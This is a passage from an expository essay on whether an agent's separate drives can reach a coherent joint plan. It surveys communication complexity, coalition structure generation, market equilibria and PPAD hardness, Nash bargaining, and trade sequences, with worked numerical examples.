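One bit isn't enough to organise the market, however. The traders still have to report their types, and the statistic has to come from records outside those reports. Vaccari also shows that using posted prices to steer buyers towards the right sellers takes more information. Honest drives wouldn't need the check, so the more useful lesson for them is that the reports are short. With four possible types, each trader's report takes two bits, so 200 traders can describe the whole market in 400 bits.

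The pattern of conflicts can also keep messages short. In *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues study the case where only two parties want each item. If linking every pair of rivals produces a tree, the parties can find the exact best allocation with little communication, even with unrestricted preferences. A party with only one rival reports how much the contested item is worth to it. The rival then works out its own best results with and without the next contested item and reports the difference, and the process continues through the tree. This can fail when the links form loops. For some patterns only slightly more complicated than trees, no protocol with modest communication can guarantee more than four fifths of the best total.

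### Do drives have private information?

The lower bounds assume that each drive has access only to its own preferences and the messages it has received. This assumption is natural for bidders, who are separate people, but less obviously so for drives within the same agent.

If a program keeps all its drives' utility functions in shared memory, any part of the program can read them. The drives then don't need to communicate, so the communication bound no longer applies. The computation can still be NP-hard, even if each drive wants only one package, which it could describe in a few bits.

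A person may be able to imagine a plan and notice how each drive reacts without having access to whatever produces the reaction. Nisan and Segal point out that the number of questions asked in this way must be at least the communication complexity divided by the information in each answer. Such questions can be inefficient even when the preferences are simple. Suppose that in the 40-hour example, the drive for company would accept only one of the 20-hour packages. Although 40 bits would be enough to identify that package, someone who could only ask about one package at a time might have to try all 138 billion.

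An agent's size also limits how complicated its drives' preferences can be. Unrestricted preferences over 60 hours would take up nearly 15,000 terabytes, even if the drive only accepted or rejected each package. A drive that fits inside a real agent must have a much shorter description, and it can send that instead. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) note in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* that if every bidder's preferences have a short description, maximising the total takes only modest communication. The exponential bound is therefore unlikely to apply in full to drives, whether or not they can read one another.

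Short descriptions don't solve the problem if only some drives have them. Qiu and colleagues prove that adding bidders who each want one package to a large group of subadditive bidders lowers the share of the maximum total value that modest communication can guarantee from a half to a third. A description much shorter than 2^*L* can also still take a long time to send. If two drives each store a yes or no for each of a billion plans, finding a plan that both accept can take on the order of a billion bits of communication, which would take about three years at ten bits a second.

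Nisan and Segal thought communication was a more severe bottleneck than computation in practice. Computers could already find the best combination of bids in auctions with hundreds of items, but simulations in which bidders communicated their preferences had handled at most about a dozen. This comparison assumes that the bidders are separate, so if drives can read one another's preferences, computation is the only bottleneck.

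## Deciding which drives should act together

The earlier examples put every drive into a single bargain, but an agent could also divide its drives among several smaller ones. For example, it might plan the hours for exercise and company together and the hours for curiosity separately. Deciding which drives to group together requires an additional search.

A coalition is a group of drives that act jointly, and a drive acting alone is a coalition of one. A coalition structure divides all the drives into non-overlapping coalitions. The characteristic function gives the value of every possible coalition, which is the most its members can achieve together. The value of a structure is the sum of its coalitions' values, and the problem is to find the structure with the highest value. As with package requests, the drives must already have fixed their weights.

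### When one big group is best

The characteristic function is superadditive if merging two coalitions never lowers their total value. A single coalition of all the drives is then at least as good as any other structure, so no search is needed. Superadditivity seems a natural assumption, because a merged coalition can always carry out the plans its parts would have carried out separately.

But merged drives have to communicate, and their joint planning problem may be so much harder that they run out of time, as Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) point out in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*. Suppose ten drives each control ten yes-or-no choices. Acting alone, each drive has 1,024 plans, so the ten drives compare 10,240 plans. Five pairs would compare about 5.2 million, and one group of ten would compare about 1.3 × 10^30. Pairs may be the largest groups that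 can finish planning in time, even though they miss any gain that needs three or more drives.

An agent divided into coalitions in this way would be only partly coherent. Each coalition could settle on its own weights and act like a single utility maximiser, but the coalitions might use different weights and would miss mutually beneficial trades with one another.

### Four drives

*Coalition Structure Generation*, a survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, gives an example with four agents, treated here as drives for rest, curiosity, exercise and company. The last column gives the best total the same drives could achieve by splitting up.

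| Coalition | Value together | Best total if split |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 30 | – |
| Curiosity | 40 | – |
| Exercise | 25 | – |
| Company | 45 | – |
| Rest, curiosity | 50 | 70 |
| Rest, exercise | 60 | 55 |
| Rest, company | 80 | 75 |
| Curiosity, exercise | 55 | 65 |
| Curiosity, company | 70 | 85 |
| Exercise, company | 80 | 70 |
| Rest, curiosity, exercise | 90 | 100 |
| Rest, curiosity, company | 120 | 120 |
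| Rest, exercise, company | 100 | 110 |
| Curiosity, exercise, company | 115 | 120 |
| All four | 140 | 150 |

The best structure pairs exercise with company, perhaps for a walk with a friend, and leaves rest and curiosity to act alone. Its total value is 30 + 40 + 80 = 150. The total is 140 if all four drives act as one group, and also 140 if each acts alone.

Four drives have 15 possible structures. One has a single group, seven have two groups, six have three, and one has four. A fifth drive can either join an existing group or start its own, so each structure with two groups produces three five-drive structures, and each structure with three groups produces four. The total for five drives is 2 + 21 + 24 + 5 = 52.

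| Drives | Coalitions | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 5.2 × 10^13 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 8.5 × 10^23 |

An agent that checks a million structures a second would need about a tenth of a second to check every structure for ten drives, and about 20 months for 20 drives.

### What a partial search can guarantee

Sandholm and colleagues arrange the structures in levels. The lowest level has one structure, with all the drives in a single group. The next level has every division into two groups, and so on up to the top, where every drive is alone. A line joins two structures if splitting one group in two turns the first into the second.

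They prove that searching the two lowest levels guarantees at least 1/*a* of the best value for *a* drives, provided that no coalition has a negative value. These levels contain 2^(*a*−1) structures, which is eight for four drives. In the example, the best of the eight is worth 145, which the agent can reach by separating either rest or exercise from the other three drives. The best structure overall is worth 150, so the search did far better than the guaranteed 37.5.

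The guarantee holds because every coalition appears in the two lowest levels, alongside a coalition of any remaining drives. The best structure found there is therefore worth at least as much as the most valuable coalition. No structure can contain more than *a* coalitions, so the optimal structure is worth at most *a* times as much as the one found.

No search of fewer structures can guarantee any share, because a coalition it missed might be worth far more than all the others. Skipping a division into two groups doesn't save work, because those two groups appear together in no other structure and the search would have to examine two others to cover them both.

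A structure that meets the guarantee may still be worse than the status quo. Suppose each drive is worth 1 alone and every larger group is worth nothing. The structures in the two lowest levels are then worth at most 1, while the structure at the top, which keeps every drive separate, is worth *a*. Checking that structure too ensures that the result is no worse than the status quo, and it doubles the guaranteed share. Further search raises the guarantee more slowly. For ten drives, the formula of Sandholm and colleagues gives these guarantees.

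| Levels searched | Structures seen | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest two | 512 | 1/10 |
| Also the top level | 513 | 1/5 |
| Also the next two from the top | 1,308 | 1/3 |
| Also the next two | 30,015 | 1/2 |
| All | 115,975 | all |

### Finding the best structure

An agent that can look up the value of each coalition, not just the total for each structure, can find the best structure without listing them all. It can reuse the method that built up the best schedule from the smallest sets of hours, this time starting with the smallest coalitions. For rest, curiosity and exercise, it compares 90 for keeping all three together with the best total for each way of splitting them in two. For the split that separates curiosity from the other two, it reuses its earlier result that rest and exercise are best together at 60, then adds curiosity's 40 to get 100.

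This method, called dynamic programming, takes (3^*n* − 1)/2 steps for *n* drives. For four drives that is 40 steps, more than the number of structures, so the agent might as well list them. From eight drives upwards, dynamic programming takes fewer steps than there are structures. For ten drives it finds the best structure in 29,524 steps, slightly fewer than the number of structures the level-by-level search must check to guarantee half of the best value. For 20 drives it takes about 1.7 billion steps. For 30, according to the survey by Rahwan and colleagues, it takes hours on a desktop computer.

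A method that is faster in theory, from Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto's *Set Partitioning via Inclusion–Exclusion*, solves the problem in about 2^*n* steps, multiplied by a power of *n*. But it multiplies numbers with hundreds of digits. When Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues (2015) implemented it for *A Hybrid Exact Algorithm for Complete Set Partitioning*, its running time grew roughly as 6^*n*. It needed more than five months for 15 agents, while their own method took a hundredth of a second.

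If the coalitions' values follow no pattern, any exact method takes exponential time, because it has to read all 2^*n* − 1 values. The problem is still hard when only a short list of coalitions is worth anything. Finding the best structure is then winner determination again, with drives in place of hours and coalitions in place of packages, and it is NP-complete.

Anytime methods, which an agent can interrupt at any moment and still get an answer, often do much better than the worst case. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2014) describes one that sorts structures by the sizes of their groups. With 24 drives, there are about 4.4 × 10^17 structures but only 1,575 patterns of sizes. Suppose instead that an agent has four drives, no single drive is worth more than 45, and no pair is worth more than 80. A structure with one pair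 and two single drives can't be worth more than 170, so if the agent has already found a structure worth 175, it can skip every structure with that pattern.

In their tests, the first solution was usually guaranteed to reach at least 40 per cent of the best value, compared with 10 per cent for the level-by-level search with 20 agents. With 27 agents, the new method found the best structure in 0.175 per cent of the time the fastest earlier exact method took. Michalak and colleagues later combined the new method with dynamic programming, which keeps the worst case at about 3^*n* steps.

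Exact methods still reach their limit at a few dozen drives. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-case time of 7.9 seconds for 22 agents. If each further agent tripled that time, 30 agents would take about 14 hours and 40 would take nearly a century.

For larger sets of drives, the agent has to give up the guarantee of finding the best structure. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents SALDAE, a method that moves from structure to structure by splitting and merging groups, and explores the route between each good structure and the next. It can handle thousands of agents. On small problems of one standard type, it found the best structure 91 per cent of the time, while two rival methods found it 7 and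 5 per cent of the time. With thousands of agents, nobody can compute the best value, so nobody can tell how close SALDAE comes to it.

A good coalition structure may be easier to find when the coalitions' values follow regular patterns. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) shows that when values follow a simple random model, some fast methods find a nearly optimal structure with high probability. It is unknown whether the values of coalitions of drives resemble that model.

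### Whether a group would break away

The thought experiment assumes that drives don't leave one deal to form a rival one. If they can leave, finding the best structure isn't enough. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings explain in *Computational Coalition Formation* that selfish agents also need a division of the gains that makes each of them willing to take part.

Suppose the members of a coalition can divide its value freely, as though it were money. A division is in the core if no group of drives could get more for its members by acting on its own. Rahwan and colleagues note in their survey that only a structure with the highest total value can have such a division, so finding a stable outcome means solving the coalition structure problem first.

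In the four-drive example, exercise and company have 80 to share, while rest gets 30 and curiosity 40. Rest and company could make 80 together, so company must get at least 50 or it would leave to join rest. Rest and exercise could make 60, so exercise must get at least 30. The only stable division therefore gives company 50 and exercise 30. If rest and company could make 81 instead, company would need 51, leaving exercise with 29, and it would do better by joining rest. The best structure would still be worth 150, but no division of its value would be stable.

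Checking a proposed division against every coalition takes 15 comparisons for four drives and about a million for 20. With many more drives, the check can be hard even when the coalitions' values are simple to describe. For example, if each pair of drives adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to any coalition that contains both, then 4,950 numbers are enough to describe the value of every coalition among a hundred drives.

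If all hundred drives form one coalition, each drive could receive half the value of every pair it belongs to. A group would then gain by leaving exactly when the values of the pairs linking its members to outsiders add up to less than zero. In that case, the group and the outsiders would make more apart than together, so no other division could satisfy both. If the drives in every pair help each other, no group would gain by leaving. If some pairs clash, deciding whether any group would gain is NP-complete, as Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994.

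Drives have no money to share, so hedonic games may describe them better. In a hedonic game, each player ranks the groups it could belong to. Suppose rest would most like to pair up with exercise, exercise with company, and company with rest, but each would prefer either partner to being alone or in a group of three. If rest and exercise pair up, company is alone and exercise will leave to join it. Company will then leave exercise for rest, and rest will leave company for exercise. No grouping is stable, so more computing power wouldn't find one. Deciding whether a hedonic game has a stable grouping is NP-hard in general.

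### How many drives an agent has

With five drives, deciding which should act together is trivial, because there are only 31 possible coalitions and 52 ways to divide the drives into coalitions. Any difficulty in finding a contract would then come from the number of joint plans or from the drives' preferences over them.

There are far more coalitions if drives are specific to a context. A wish to rest after work on Monday may behave differently from a wish to rest on Sunday morning. If five drives each take a different form in 20 contexts, there are 100 drives and about 1.3 × 10^30 coalitions, too many for any method to read a separate value for each.

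A modeller can't always avoid this by choosing a small number of drives. In Wentworth's committees, the agent's preferences determine how few members can reproduce them, and that number may be large. Similarities between drives can reduce the number of coalitions to consider. If the hundred drives were five kinds with 20 identical members each, coalitions would differ only in how many drives of each kind they included, which leaves about 4.1 million cases. Drives from different contexts may also have little to gain from one another, in which case most coalitions aren't worth considering.

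The standard model assumes that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what the other drives do. This assumption can fail when drives share a body. If company's group fills Saturday night, for example, rest's group has a worse Sunday. According to the survey by Rahwan and colleagues, when such effects can take any form, the agent can't infer anything about the value of one coalition structure from the value of another, so it has to check them all. Even 20 drives would then be too many for most purposes.

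Putting all the drives in one coalition, as someone who expects drives to become coherent could suggest, would avoid the search for groups. This would work for any number of drives if merging required no computation. But the hundred drives would still have to find a joint plan, and the computation needed to find one gave them a reason to form smaller groups.

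## Prices and bargaining solutions as ways to settle a deal

However an agent groups its drives, each group has to settle on one joint plan, and its members may find many plans acceptable. Economists have two standard ways to choose among them. A market sets prices and lets each participant buy what it likes best within its budget, while a bargaining solution picks the deal that scores highest on a fixed formula. Drives that adopted such a rule in advance wouldn't need to negotiate their weights, but the agent would still have to compute the resulting plan.

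### Multiplying the gains

John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the status quo. In the evening example, the documentary beats the sofa by 1 for rest, 3 for curiosity and 5 for company, so its product is 15. If the drives instead use a lottery that picks the documentary with probability 0.81 and the early night with probability 0.19, their average gains are 1.57, 2.81 and 3.86. The product is then about 17, the highest of any lottery over the five plans.

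The rule suits drives because it doesn't compare one drive's utility with another's. Doubling every figure in the column for rest would double every product, so the rule would still pick the same lottery. The rule considers only deals that leave no drive worse off, and it picks one that benefits every drive whenever such a deal exists.

The Nash bargaining solution also supplies the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. A small change to the lottery raises the product of the drives' gains only if their changes in utility, each divided by that drive's gain, add up to more than zero. The winning lottery therefore maximises a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, in which each drive's weight is one divided by its gain from that lottery. In the example, rest gains least, so its weight is about two and a half times that of company. If the drives apply the rule once, to a plan for all their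 future choices, they give the agent a single utility function, but if they apply it afresh every evening, the weights depend on that evening's options.

Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. This sum is concave, so a lottery that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. With five plans, a computer can find that lottery almost instantly. But when plans have many interacting features, looking for a useful adjustment means maximising a weighted sum, the same hard step as in the search for any mutually beneficial lottery.

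### Budgets and endowments

In a Fisher market, every buyer has a fixed budget, and there is one unit of each good. Money has no use except to buy the goods. A market equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation in which every buyer gets the best bundle it can afford and demand for each good equals supply. In an exchange market, or Arrow–Debreu market, the buyers start with goods instead of money, sell them at the market prices and spend the proceeds. If the buyers are drives, the money would be tokens that exist only in the calculation.

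Suppose two drives, rest and company, can share two goods, Friday evening and Saturday evening, by the hour. Rest values all of Friday at 2 and all of Saturday at 3, while company values them at 1 and 4. Utilities are linear, so half an evening is worth half as much. Each drive has one token.

If each evening cost one token, both drives would choose Saturday. The market clears when Friday costs 0.80 and Saturday costs 1.20. At these prices, Rest gets 2.5 units of utility per token from either evening, so it can maximize its utility by buying all of Friday and spending its remaining 0.20 on a sixth of Saturday. Company gets 3.33 per token from Saturday and only 1.25 from Friday, so it buys the other five sixths of Saturday.

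A computer can find these prices without simulating any trade. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that when utilities are linear, an allocation is an equilibrium if it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, each multiplied by the buyer's budget. This is a convex program, in which the computer climbs a single smooth hill with no false summits. With equal budgets, it amounts to maximising the product of the utilities. If rest gets Friday and a share *x* of Saturday, the product is

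(2 + 3*x*) × 4(1 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* is one sixth. The program also produces the prices, because the price of a good is the rate at which the maximum would rise if there were slightly more of it. An extra sliver of Saturday is worth 3 per evening to rest, whose utility is 2.5, so it raises the logarithm at a rate of 3/2.5 = 1.2.

The outcome of a Fisher market does not depend on the status quo. Suppose the drive for rest already controls Saturday and the drive for company controls Friday, giving them utilities of 3 and 1.

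| Rule | Rest's share of Saturday | Rest's utility | Company's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | all | 3 | 1 |
| Fisher market, equal budgets | 1/6 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Exchange market | 1/3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Nash bargaining | 13/24 | 3.63 | 1.83 |

All three rules give Friday to rest, but the Fisher market leaves rest worse off than before, so rest would refuse the deal. An exchange market can't leave a drive worse off, since each drive can always afford what it started with. Here, though, company gets the entire gain, because the market clears only when Friday costs two thirds as much as Saturday, and at that price rest is indifferent between the two evenings. Nash bargaining divides the gain between the two drives.

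The rules lead to different evenings, but all of them are consistent with the same weights. With a weight of 4 on rest's utility and 3 on company's, all three outcomes score 20 and the status quo scores 15. Every split of Saturday has the same score under those weights, so the rules differ only in how they break the tie.

### When prices become hard to find

Few drives have linear preferences. For example, a fourth hour of company is usually worth less than the first. The simplest model of this is a separable piecewise-linear concave utility. The value of each good rises in straight segments, each no steeper than the one before, and the drive's total utility is the sum of these values. To the drive for company, the first two hours on Friday might be worth 3 each and any further hours 1 each.

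This small change makes equilibrium prices PPAD-hard to find, as Xi Chen and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2009 and Vijay Vazirani and Mihalis Yannakakis in 2011. Their proofs covered only exact or very nearly exact equilibria. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) shows that much rougher approximations are also hard to find. In its version of an ε-approximate equilibrium, there is one unit of each good, every buyer gets a bundle that is exactly optimal at the given prices, and total demand for each good may differ from one unit by up to ε. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete (PPAD-hard and itself in PPAD) for any constant ε below 1/11. Unless PPAD problems can be solved quickly, no fast method can always bring supply and demand to within 9 per cent of each other. The same bound holds for exchange markets.

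The proof builds a market whose prices behave like a logic circuit, with a low price for a good standing for 0 and a high price for 1. One price can reverse another. For example, suppose a drive has one token, buys half of Friday first, and spends the rest on Saturday. If Friday costs 0.2, the drive has 0.9 left for Saturday, and if Friday costs 1.8, it has only 0.1 left. A high price for Friday therefore pushes down the price of Saturday. By linking buyers of this general kind, Deligkas and colleagues imitate circuits whose outputs feed back into their inputs. Finding equilibrium prices then means finding values that are consistent across the whole circuit, which is PPAD-complete.

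A market of this kind needs many buyers and many goods. According to Deligkas and colleagues, Nikhil Devanur and Ravi Kannan found a polynomial-time method in 2008 for computing exact equilibria when either number is fixed. The method therefore covers an agent with five drives and separable preferences, although the computation could still be slow, because a polynomial can have a large exponent.

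Prices can be hard to find when the things being traded are burdens, even if preferences are linear. In a market for chores, each participant must earn a set amount by taking on work, and an equilibrium sets wages at which every chore gets fully done. *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is complete for CLS, a class of problems within PPAD that also has no known fast general method. A fast method does exist if two underlying factors account for all of the drives' dislikes.

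### An efficient deal without market prices

An efficient allocation can be easy to find even when prices are hard to find. When drives have separable concave utilities and goods are divisible, an agent with fixed weights can divide each good by accepting the largest weighted gains first, as it did with interchangeable hours. If no drive may fall below its status quo, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer can still solve quickly. Maximising the product of the gains is a convex program, which is also easy to solve.

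Maximizing the product also no longer gives the market-clearing prices it gave in the linear case, because the budgets no longer balance. Suppose that only rest wants Friday, and that it values the first half of the evening at 4 and the second half at 1. If rest gets all of Friday, its utility is 5, but a small additional amount would add utility at a rate of only 2 per evening. The convex program therefore prices Friday at 2/5, or 0.4 tokens, which leaves rest with 0.6 of its 1 token. If rest values Saturday at all, it will try to buy some, and demand for Saturday will exceed supply.

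The allocation would be an equilibrium if each drive's budget happened to equal the cost of its bundle. The hard part is finding prices that fit budgets chosen in advance. Nisan and Segal proved that any protocol that finds the highest total must also reveal prices, but those prices don't have to fit budgets, so the two results are compatible.

Drives that accept any contract better than the status quo do not need this extra condition. It would matter if each drive insisted on choosing its own hours at posted prices, but the drives could avoid that difficulty by agreeing on a joint plan. The PPAD results are therefore weak evidence that drives would remain at an inefficient plan.

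The computation can also be made easier if the drives accept bundles worse than the best they can buy. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) study markets in which each buyer gets at least a share 1 − δ of the highest utility available to it at the given prices. They report a result by Jugal Garg and colleagues that the allocation maximizing the product of the buyers' utilities always has prices at which every good sells out and every buyer gets at least half of the utility it could get from its best bundle. This gives a fast method for δ = 1/2.

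For some much smaller constant δ, the problem is PPAD-hard if a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD is true. In a network of arithmetic gates that can feed back into one another, finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. The conjecture is that this remains true when a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail. Deligkas and colleagues also proved a converse, that the conjecture is true if finding such bundles is PPAD-hard for some constant δ in a broad class of markets that includes their own. OpenAI proved a stronger form of the conjecture in September 2026, so the result for markets now depends only on PPAD itself being hard. It is unknown where between that small δ and one half the problem becomes easy.

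### One hour each

Prices and bargaining differ again when drives share things by lottery. Suppose there are as many drives as free hours, and each drive must get exactly one hour. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed giving everyone one token to buy probabilities of getting each item. Each buyer's probabilities must add up to 1, and at equilibrium prices the buyers' demands combine into a lottery over complete assignments.

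Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the price of one option can reduce a drive's demand for another. Suppose a drive has 1 token to spend. Its favourite hour is worth 1 and costs 2 tokens per unit of probability, while its second choice is worth 0.5 and is free. The drive buys a half chance of each. If the price of the second choice rises to 0.5 tokens, the drive buys a one-third chance of its favourite and a two-thirds chance of the other. It now buys less of its favourite, whose price hasn't changed, so its preferences violate the gross substitutes condition that made it safe to raise prices step by step.

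*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a third level of utility can make the prices hard to find. If each buyer has only two levels, such as "fine" and "useless", a fast method finds an exact equilibrium. If every buyer uses the same three levels, 0, *a* and 1, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for any fixed fraction *a*, where each of the *N* buyers may overspend and fall short of its best affordable utility by a margin proportional to 1/*N*. Given the PCP-for-PPAD result, the problem is hard even for some margin that doesn't shrink as the market grows. A polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a margin of 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

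Nash bargaining avoids the difficulty. Mojtaba Hosseini and Vazirani wrote the bargaining version of this problem as a convex program, and Ioannis Panageas, Thorben Tröbst and Vazirani designed fast algorithms for it. According to Panageas and colleagues, these algorithms lead to an efficient lottery in which no buyer values another's chances at much more than twice its own. Removing the remaining envy is much harder. Tröbst and Vazirani proved that finding a lottery that is both efficient and envy-free is PPAD-complete.

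Drives can therefore find a good bargain quickly, but they may not be able to find one that is also exactly fair. This holds only if no drive's preferences depend on which hours the others get.

### Goods that the drives can't divide

Maximising the product is NP-hard if the drives can't share items or use lotteries. Suppose two drives agree that four blocks of time are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, or 29 altogether. An even split would give the highest product, 14.5 × 14.5 = 210.25, but the closest the drives can get is 13 and 16, for a product of 208. Deciding whether a long list of numbers can be split evenly is a version of the subset-sum problem.

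Researchers usually measure approximations by Nash social welfare, which is the geometric mean of the drives' utilities. For two drives, this is the square root of the product of their utilities, and for three it is the cube root. The best guarantee a fast method can give depends on how the drives value combinations.

| Values of combinations | Guaranteed share of the highest geometric mean |
|---|---|
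| Additive | Slightly more than 69 per cent |
| Additive, with some drives counting more than others | 69 per cent |
| Diminishing returns | A fixed share, however many drives there are |
| Subadditive | A fixed share, however many drives there are |
| Increasing returns | NP-hard to approximate |

The figure of 69 per cent is the inverse of *e*^(1/*e*), about 1.445, which is the ratio of the best geometric mean to the one the method finds. *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) improved this ratio by a small constant, the first progress since 2018. Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the maximum unless P equals NP.

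Increasing returns are harder to handle because a product is zero if any one factor is zero. Suppose every drive needs a morning and an evening together, and each has a list of pairs that would do. Deciding whether all the drives can get a suitable pair is NP-complete. If they can't, the product is zero, so a method that guaranteed any share of the maximum would also decide whether they can. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) gives a different proof, based on the problem of finding the fewest nodes that touch every link in a network.

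The guarantees in the table apply to utilities measured from zero. Bargaining uses the product of the drives' gains over the status quo, and no guarantee is possible for that product, even with additive values. In the earlier swap between drives A and B, suppose A values its block at 6.75 and B values it at 7.25. Both can gain only if B can offer items worth exactly 7, so a method that guaranteed even a tiny share of the best product would solve every subset-sum problem.

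When values are additive, lotteries again remove the obstacle, and the problem becomes a convex program. In the four-block example, tossing a coin to decide which drive gets the share worth 13 and which gets the share worth 16 gives each drive the ideal 14.5 on average.

### Is PPAD really hard?

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast methods, so the belief that market prices are hard to find rests on other evidence. Some of it comes from decades of work on Nash equilibrium, the central problem in PPAD. In a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. The best known polynomial-time method achieves an ε of about 0.31 for two players and about 0.5 for three. As the number of players grows, ε approaches 1, which guarantees nothing.

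A slower method works for any fixed ε. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises over only about log *n*/ε² of the *n* available actions. A computer can try all these small combinations in about *n*^(log *n*) steps for a fixed ε. With 1,000 actions, *n*^(log *n*) is about 10^30 (using base-2 logarithms), compared with a billion for *n*^3.

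*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that, for some constant ε, no method can do much better if PPAD-ETH is true. PPAD-ETH is the hypothesis that following a path to its end, the problem that defines PPAD, takes close to exponential time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended the result to errors that shrink as the game grows, also assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. In that case, the exponent must grow almost as fast as 1/ε², so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exponent.

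Allowing a larger error doesn't help if there are enough players. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) turn a small game into one with more players, so that even a very poor approximate equilibrium of the new game yields a good one for the original. Therefore, under PPAD-ETH, for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method can find an ε-approximate equilibrium.

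PPAD-ETH is modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. Deng and colleagues explain that the refutation doesn't directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because the new algorithms reduce the exponent only by factors that grow like powers of a logarithm, and PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of that size. But much of the case for both hypotheses was that nobody had found a faster method, and that now looks like weaker evidence. The more modest claim that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time method could still be true if PPAD-ETH is false.

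Cryptography provides firmer grounds, surveyed in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026). The usual approach is to hide a long computation in a path. Each point on the path records one stage of the computation, along with evidence that the earlier stages were correct, so reaching the end gives the result. One suitable computation squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number. Nobody knows a shortcut for this without the fixed number's factors.

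Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen gave the first proof of this kind in 2015. It relied on the very strong assumption that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. Later proofs used assumptions that are more common in cryptography, such as the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. In 2026, Choudhuri based the hardness of PPAD on that of the Short Integer Solution problem, which asks for small whole-number coefficients that make a combination of given vectors equal zero modulo a fixed number.

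These proofs also show how to generate PPAD problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case. A fast general method for finding market prices would solve those problems, and therefore the Short Integer Solution problem, which cryptographers have used to build digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers.

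## Reaching efficiency through a sequence of small trades

Drives that can't compute their best joint plan can still improve the one they have. They can accept any change that suits all the drives it affects, treat the result as the new status quo, and repeat until they can't find another such change.

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) analyses this process for agents, here the drives, that exchange indivisible items. A deal moves from one division of the items to another, and may include side payments, in some currency, that add up to zero. A deal is individually rational if some set of payments leaves every drive that takes part better off. A restriction on deal size limits how many items, or how many drives, a single deal may involve.

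For example, suppose curiosity holds Friday and Saturday evenings. It values Friday alone at 2, Saturday alone at 3 and both together at 7. The drive for company values either evening alone at 3 and both together at 8. If curiosity sold only Friday, it would give up 4 in value, and if it sold only Saturday, it would give up 5, but company would gain only 3 either way. If curiosity sells both evenings for 7.5, each drive gains 0.5.

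Payments can make a deal benefit every drive exactly when the deal raises the drives' total utility, measured in the currency. The drives that gain can then compensate those that lose, and all can share the surplus.

### Kinds of contract

In 1998, Tuomas Sandholm distinguished four basic kinds of contract. Each can be the only kind that helps.

| Contract | What changes hands | When only this kind helps |
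|---|---|---|
| One-item | One item passes from one drive to another | Curiosity values rest's only evening more than rest does, and has no evening to offer in return |
| Cluster | Several items pass from one drive to another | Curiosity holds both evenings in the example above |
| Swap | Two drives exchange one item each | Each drive can use only one evening and slightly prefers the other's |
| Multi-party | Several drives pass single items among themselves | Each of three drives can use only one evening, slightly prefers the next drive's, and has no use for the third |

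If the drives leave out any of the four kinds of deal, they may get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no permitted deal improves even though a better plan exists. They can get stuck even with all four, because some improvements require a single deal that combines several kinds. For instance, one drive may have to trade two evenings, which are useful only as a pair, for a single one.

Endriss and colleagues strengthen Sandholm's result. For almost any deal, however large, there are preferences under which the drives can reach the highest total only by making exactly that deal. The exceptions are deals that amount to two separate deals between different sets of drives. Earlier statements of the theorem did not include these exceptions.

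To see why, take a deal that rearranges the holdings of five drives and can't be split in this way. Each drive assigns a value of 1 to the package it would receive. Four of them also assign 1 to the package they hold now, and all other packages are worth 0 to them all. The total value is 4 now and would be 5 after the deal. Any other division gives at least one drive a package it values at 0, so the total can't exceed 4. No smaller deal raises the total, so none is individually rational, even as a first step.

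### Where the trades end

If the drives can make deals of any size, every sequence of individually rational deals ends at the highest possible total. The sequence must end because each deal raises the total, so no division of the items can recur, and there are only finitely many divisions. It can't end at a lower total, because a deal that moves straight to the best division would still be individually rational. The drives then maximise a single weighted sum, with weights set by the currency, as we would expect from the argument for coherence.

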